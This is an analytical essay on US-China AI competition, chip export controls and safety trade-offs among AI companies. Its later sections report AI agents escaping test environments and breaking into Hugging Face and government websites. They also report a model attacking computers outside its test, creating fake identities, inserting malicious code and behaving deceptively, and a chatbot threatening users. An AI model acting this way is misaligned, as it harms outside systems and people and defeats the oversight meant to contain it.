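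Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, before most people in Washington had heard of the model. Republicans had promised to cancel it in their platform the previous summer. R1 therefore cannot have caused the decision, though it later gave him a better argument for it.

The dates also rule out DeepSeek as the reason for Stargate. On 21 January, six days before the stock market fell, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced that they would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The money was private, and builders were already at work on the first site, in Texas. The White House gave the companies publicity and promised help with permits.

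R1 seems to have had more influence on companies than on governments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the success of Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, led OpenAI and other American companies to reconsider what they gave away. They also write that when DeepSeek and another company, Zhipu, matched the best Western models in 2024, the Chinese government responded by putting more effort into getting businesses to use AI.

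### A plan for winning the race

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by describing a race for "global dominance", and wrote that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). It told federal agencies to remove regulations, approve data centres faster, discourage the states from regulating AI, and buy more AI, above all for the Defense Department.

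A plan of this kind can redirect agencies, but only Congress can provide new money or override state laws. The three executive orders Trump signed that day had more immediate force. One sped up permits for data centres, and another promoted exports of American AI. The third, which had little to do with China, barred the government from buying models with what he considered a left-wing bias.

Officials disagreed about what winning meant. Biden's advisers had wanted the United States to reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, called the idea that AGI was near "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. If he is right, selling chips to China may help the United States win, but it would hurt the country's chances of reaching AGI first.

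Supporters of both views could use China to justify almost any policy. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its suggestions for the plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with rules. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, suspects the motives behind much of this talk, and points out that defence contractors and the offices that buy from them both gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory. Many of the proposals would have suited the companies even if China had no AI industry, so fear of China may not have changed their requests much, but it probably helped them get what they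 asked for more often.

The rhetoric had some effect abroad. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that its first line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it fits the security dilemma.

In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers and data for AI research. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. The laboratories already had most of the machines, and an executive order cannot appropriate money, so the comparison reflected a sense of urgency more than new spending.

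By September 2026 Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although his government had agreed to talk to China about the dangers. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising outside evaluations and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it created no legal duties. The same day Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

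### Speed in the armed forces

In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth plainly put speed ahead of reliability. He wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins", and he accepted imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

He had some reason to worry about China. The State Council's 2017 plan called for using AI in weapons and command decisions, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. But his argument assumes a country must choose between speed and reliability. A weapon that fails in battle also puts its owner behind, and a commander who cannot trust a system may not use it. The argument is strongest for uses such as paperwork and logistics, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, and weakest for systems that choose targets.

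In early 2026 the Pentagon also came into conflict with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, which wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The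 appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The legal argument was about whether the Pentagon could depend on an American company, not about China. But a government that believes it is in a race is less willing to tolerate a supplier that sets conditions.

### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction, and that almost everyone who tells its stronger versions is in the West. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes. In his view the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his paper at length.

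Chinese policy documents largely support him on superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, the country's most detailed AI strategy, aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording does not suggest a crash programme. Zhang and Huo (2025), writing in the Communist Party's newspaper, quote Xi Jinping's instruction to "stress application orientation". Pan, whose ideas shaped the 2017 plan, wrote that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within sixty years.

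These documents show that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI. The 2017 plan refers to building a "first-mover advantage", and in the passage that Zhang and Huo quote, Xi also calls for a "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates resources on a goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes too far if he means that the language of competition is an American invention. However, the government describes leadership in industry and research, with no point after which the loser can never catch up.

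China's spending fits this description. Shanghai offers subsidies for research on "next-generation artificial general intelligence", but Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* reports that the city pays at most 30 percent of a project's costs, up to 50 million yuan, or about $7 million. The Shanghai Municipal Government mentions a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Transformer also found no attempt by the Chinese government to centralise the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

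The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that their companies want to develop AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Many Western scholars nevertheless treat the race as real. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that it will intensify as the two countries come closer to AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. Both could be right about the rivalry even if Beijing is not pursuing superintelligence. Other signs of a race include the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and a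 Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

The evidence that China is not racing has weaknesses too. Much of it comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote both the paper and the Wire China article, and the Transformer article draws on research he did with its author. Nearly all of the evidence is also public, and a government could keep a secret project out of its five-year plan. American experts were wrong by years about when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. However, a secret AI project would still need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China is short of.

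In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) concluded that, as of October 2026, China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They saw none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They add that the United States has not been consistent either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Their conclusion seems right on the evidence so far.

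China could still start racing to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI, and that the United States should build a commanding lead before it did. Rendall and colleagues also think China could start to race, but they expect American talk of a race to persuade it. The two sides disagree less about China's present policy than about what would change it. If China will race as soon as it sees what AI can do, American restraint would only lose the United States time. But if China would race mainly out of fear of the United States, American efforts to get ahead would create the rival used to justify them. The achievements of AI in 2026 will test the first possibility, because Chinese leaders can read about them.

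Chinese companies are close enough to the leaders for such a decision to matter. In 2021, Nicholson put China a year or two behind. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The full gap may be larger, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. This gap is not evidence of what the Chinese government wants, since companies can stay close behind by learning from their competitors' products, as DeepSeek did with o1. A clearer sign of a change in policy would be a decision in Beijing to move advanced chips from ordinary businesses to a single project.

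## Export controls on chips as a way to slow a rival

Advanced chips are scarce in China partly because the United States has restricted their sale since October 2022. Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States and its allies earlier used such controls to limit sales of computers to the Soviet Union.

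### Computers for the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called COCOM to agree on which goods to keep from communist countries. Computers were among the most restricted. Soviet computers challenged Western ones in the late 1950s, but Soviet industry struggled to mass-produce them. In 1967 the United States gave in to pressure from its European allies and began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to buying foreign machines and copying Western designs. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister, later said this was the wrong choice.

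*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) concludes that American and Soviet policies widened the technology gap far more than anyone had expected. The main evidence that the American decision prompted the Soviet one is that the Soviet decision followed so quickly. Central planning also held Soviet computing back, and many industrial managers distrusted computers, so the gap might have grown even without export controls. The Soviet Union gave up on its own designs when the West relaxed its controls, which suggests that selling a rival mediocre technology can sometimes hold it back more than selling it nothing.

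### The rules of October 2022

Before 2018 the United States let its chip companies sell a wide range of products in China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, these sales brought in revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this policy in a speech on 16 September 2022. He argued that advanced chips were so basic to other technologies that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) also describes a competitor willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States. He thought controls could do more than prevent sales, because those imposed on Russia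 that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. The Russian example shows that controls can hurt an army that depends on imports, but it is weaker evidence that they can hold back a country with a large chip industry of its own.

In late August, the government told the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to limit some sales to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The full rules, issued on 7 October, covered AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and work by Americans that helped China produce such chips. Officials would review most applications to sell the restricted chips with a presumption of denial.

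The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the official reasons for the controls. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wrote that China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's aim, stated in its 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. The danger that people might lose control of AI was not among the reasons.

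A chip came under the rules if it met two tests:

1. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for each other.
2. Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

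### Chips designed to fit the rules

The rules restricted only chips that reached the thresholds for both processing power and connection speed, so a manufacturer could avoid them by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its processing power. Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rules and continued selling to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, this was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips that together would be as powerful as the forbidden ones. The legal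 news site Mondaq gives the second threshold as a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 and measures 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it is restricted. A chip with the same score that measures 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5, which is below the threshold.

The new rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres, although the bureau asked for public comment on the risks of such rentals.

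Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which stayed below the new thresholds. The thresholds covered how fast a chip calculates but not how fast it reads its memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users. David Feith, who supports the controls and has written for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI on a large scale.

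### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and allowed H20 sales again in July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the company's second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

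China was as much a rival in July as it had been in April. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* connects the changes to the controls with the tariff dispute at the time. If so, the government was using the controls partly to bargain over trade, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the largest possible lead.

A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case decisions. Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers to Chinese companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. A congressional committee released these figures in November, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Almost a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba,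 Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, or roughly 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. But on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company was under pressure in Washington over whether it had complied with export rules.

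### Renting chips abroad

Two days later the government restricted the rental of chips, three years after it first asked for comments on the subject. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters or parents were exempt from this second requirement if the seller reported the sales. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

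The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined processing score of 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones. That equals 2,500 chips that just meet the 2022 threshold, or about 760 H800s, which score nearly 16,000 each. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it based R1, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Within the limit, the same training would take about five months. The limit therefore slows a company that wants to repeat DeepSeek's work but does not stop it, though training a much larger model would take impractically long.

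### How much the controls slowed Chinese AI

DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the first version of the rules was badly designed than that the controls failed, because the H800 chips it used were legal to sell to China until the rules of October 2023 took effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The shortage may have pushed his engineers to find methods that needed less computing power, and those methods would still be useful if chips became plentiful.

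Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies have, because some of it is hidden. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right, smuggling that year was on the same scale as Nvidia's legal sales in the third quarter of 2026.

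Individual cases of chip diversion are hard to prove. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion involving Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 Democrats in Congress were still asking whether officials had mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

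China's own chipmakers are also selling more. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that they will have half of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2026. However, a fall in imports would raise their share even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before, and market share does not measure the quality of the chips.

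In a letter of 12 November 2026, US senators cited estimates that the most capable Chinese AI was six to nine months behind American AI. In 2021, before the controls, Nicholson estimated the gap at one to two years. These estimates don't establish that the controls have failed, because they may not measure the same thing, and without controls the gap might have closed completely. AI has also advanced faster since 2021, so six months can now cover more progress than a year did then. The lag between the best models doesn't measure how many people and businesses a country can serve once it has a good model, which chips affect directly.

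The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, since they keep looking for ways around the rules. It is uncertain how many months this has delayed them, and restricting chips does little to stop them from learning from American products, as DeepSeek did with o1.

### Time for safety or a stronger rival

Some people support the controls because they want more time to make AI safe. If Chinese companies are a year behind, American ones can spend some of that year on testing without losing their lead. This is partly why Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for tighter controls in an essay in September 2026. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony".

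The argument depends on American companies slowing down, but the controls do not require them to, and they worry about competing with each other even when China is far behind. The argument also conflicts with Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because slowing down for caution would shrink that lead.

Critics think export controls strengthen the rival in the long run. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that they have sped up Chinese investment in chips and may have cost American companies sales that would have paid for research. One alternative it describes is a sliding scale that would let American companies keep selling China chips that are some way behind the best. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) also predict a faster switch to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs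 to the Communist Party, which would like the controls lifted, but the prediction is reasonable because a company that cannot rely on a foreign supplier has a strong reason to help a domestic one improve.

The H200 decision partly tested whether scarcity was driving China towards self-reliance. If it was, the chance to buy good American chips should have weakened the effort, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1967. But CSIS reports that the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Chinese leaders may have wanted independence all along, since their 2017 plan already listed high-end chips as a weakness. Or three years of changing rules may have convinced them that the United States could cut off supplies at any time. In that case, the controls contributed to China's push for self-reliance, and relaxing them came too late to reverse it.

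Comparing Chinese budgets and orders from before and after October 2022 would help to separate these explanations, especially if the comparison included older types of chips that the United States did not restrict. CSIS finds that Chinese buyers are switching to domestic suppliers for those chips too, partly because they fear future controls, but also because the government tells them to and domestic chips have become more competitive. So the controls are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

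To find out whether the controls delayed China, researchers would need to compare how much computing power Chinese factories have added with how much China would otherwise have imported, measured by chip performance. The requests for 3.4 million chips in six months give a rough idea of demand, although companies may ask for more than they need when they expect a partial refusal. If domestic production made up the difference within a year or two, the delay was short. Evidence that the extra time was used for safety would have to come from American companies, such as records showing that they tested models for longer when their lead over China grew.

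It is harder to tell whether the controls have made the rivalry more hostile. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", and a policy of keeping China as far behind as possible gives Chinese leaders reason to expect hostility. Yet the two governments agreed to discuss the dangers of AI in September 2026, while controls were in force. If Chinese negotiators refuse to agree on safety measures until they can buy chips, that will be much stronger evidence of harm than Beijing's public complaints.

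## Competition between AI companies since ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the United States began restricting chip sales to China. Google, whose search business the chatbot threatened, reacted within weeks, while governments took months.

### How Google and Microsoft came to release chatbots

OpenAI planned to launch a new model, GPT-4, early in 2023, but its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. In mid-November 2022 they told staff to release one that used an older model, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later, according to the New York Times. Anthropic had trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but had held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Holding it back can have delayed the race by a few months at most.

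Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the public when ChatGPT was released about a year and a half later. Such models state falsehoods confidently, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answers questions directly also leaves less room for the advertisements that pay for search. The New York Times reported that in December managers declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. On 6 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA.

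Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Within days, users with early access found that Bing could become hostile in long conversations. It threatened some of them and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It could have known about the problem earlier, because in November a user of a test version in India had complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude and would not accept correction.

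In an advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Before Bard opened to the public in March, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed their analysis to senior managers, who chose a limited release.

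Chatbots were still unreliable, but managers at both companies had become willing to release systems with faults they would earlier have wanted to fix. In an internal email obtained by the New York Times, a Microsoft executive wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things the company could fix later.

Google's fear of losing its search business was exaggerated, at least in the short run. Its search revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, and Bing's market share hardly changed. Google might have done worse if it had not responded. The roles reversed in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released a strong new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, but said it had been working on the model for months, so the alarm may have brought the release forward only slightly.

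Fixing faults later is a reasonable policy for a chatbot that insults people, but a much worse one for AI agents that can break into other organisations' computers, as some did in 2026.

### Testing time and departures

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it. It also asked forecasters how the launch would affect competition, and they thought waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up. OpenAI launched the model in March 2023 anyway. By then, Microsoft had been running a version of it in Bing for five weeks.

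Later models went through some tests much faster. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into one week and had invited staff to the launch party before knowing the results. The company admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate the model o3, which its sources blamed on competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

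OpenAI responded that it was now improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up while continuing slower examinations by experts. A computer can repeat a known test thousands of times a day, so a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to find those. The reports come mostly from unnamed people at one company. They are good evidence that outside testers got less time, but weaker evidence that the models became less safe as a result.

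Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret, because people also leave for money or a better job. The clearest case is Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence and resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several more people left in 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, but did not give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that August. If he is right, competition for staff can also slow a company's AI development.

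Many specialists believe competitive pressure is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in late 2025 that asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. Competition ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They thought practical countermeasures would reduce this to below 10 percent. These estimates are opinions, and the financial threshold is low enough that one very expensive accident could reach it. The survey also grouped competition among companies and states into one risk, so its results don't show which the experts feared more.

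### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies have published policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and tell the public about the adjustment. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy also made some precautions depend on whether other companies took them.

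This has some logic, because if a rival has already given the public a system that can help make a biological weapon, withholding a second one prevents less harm. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, and it stands to make money by deciding that one has. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those leaders. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

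### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to make them safe. The policy defined levels of danger, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last, and barred Anthropic from training or releasing a model at any level until that level's safeguards were in place. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

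In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. A footnote in the new version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would have to admit how large that risk was and press the US government to regulate. By the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the promise already depended partly on what rivals did.

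The third version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strong safeguards against the worst dangers are now in the second group. Anthropic itself promises to publish safety goals and report its progress on them, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also says it will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The old policy would have required it to stop even if it was behind.

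Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, so a rule with fixed levels was hard to apply. Some of the safeguards it had promised, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments, were probably impossible for a company without government help. It had also hoped that its promise would lead to similar rules for everyone, but Washington had turned against regulation. Its main argument was that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

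The technical reasons are persuasive. A rule that forces a company to stop when a model crosses a threshold also gives its staff a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it, and vague tests make that easy. The argument about competition is weaker, because one company's pause, besides taking it out of the race, can warn governments and customers that something is wrong and make it easier for a worried competitor to pause too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within eight months of Anthropic's first, so other companies did pay attention to its promises. Nobody knows what a pause would have achieved, because Anthropic never had to carry one out under the old policy.

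Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the new policy's openness but worried that without fixed lines, danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

Criticism grew much harsher in the autumn. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and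 Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Some of the signers want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have been asking for a stricter promise to pause. The statement is also not evidence that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous. But Anthropic partly concedes the facts in the central accusation. In September Dario Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to help build its successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that he feared a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He and his critics disagree about whether having a careful company at the front makes that race less dangerous.

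In the same essay Amodei made a new unilateral promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments. He also called for slowing the whole industry through coordination and law. Two months later OpenAI took in evaluators from METR and three other organisations, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic's precaution, as Amodei hoped competitors would, although its own security failures may also have given it a reason to act. The new promise is also much easier to keep, because Anthropic has not promised to stop if evaluators report that it is careless.

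### OpenAI delays one model and shelves another

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta.

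A week later, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, set out stricter monitoring and isolation for models in training. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run and had not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

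OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. By then it had concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, so it restricted the most dangerous functions to a small group of testers. It believed Astra was its best-behaved model yet. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving a very hard task, the previous model tried this 56 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

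Outside testers got a different result. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into public projects. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result less certain, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both can be accurate. Together they suggest that a few weeks of extra work fixed the behaviour OpenAI was looking for but missed other problems.

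On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them first. It was also more persistent, which customers want. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

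OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. The company gave up a finished product a day before its annual conference for software developers, and some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) rejects the suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors were reacting badly to talk of danger. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making it, since its rivals had a strong incentive to take advantage of the delay.

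OpenAI was also under pressure from outside. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused its most advanced training again the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in August against companies that did not slow down, just over a week before OpenAI said it would do so. Releasing a deceptive model then could have harmed OpenAI more than waiting, whereas Bing's threats to its users in 2023 had done Microsoft very little harm. That risk makes the decision to wait less selfless, but it also means that fear of a scandal can offset fear of a competitor.

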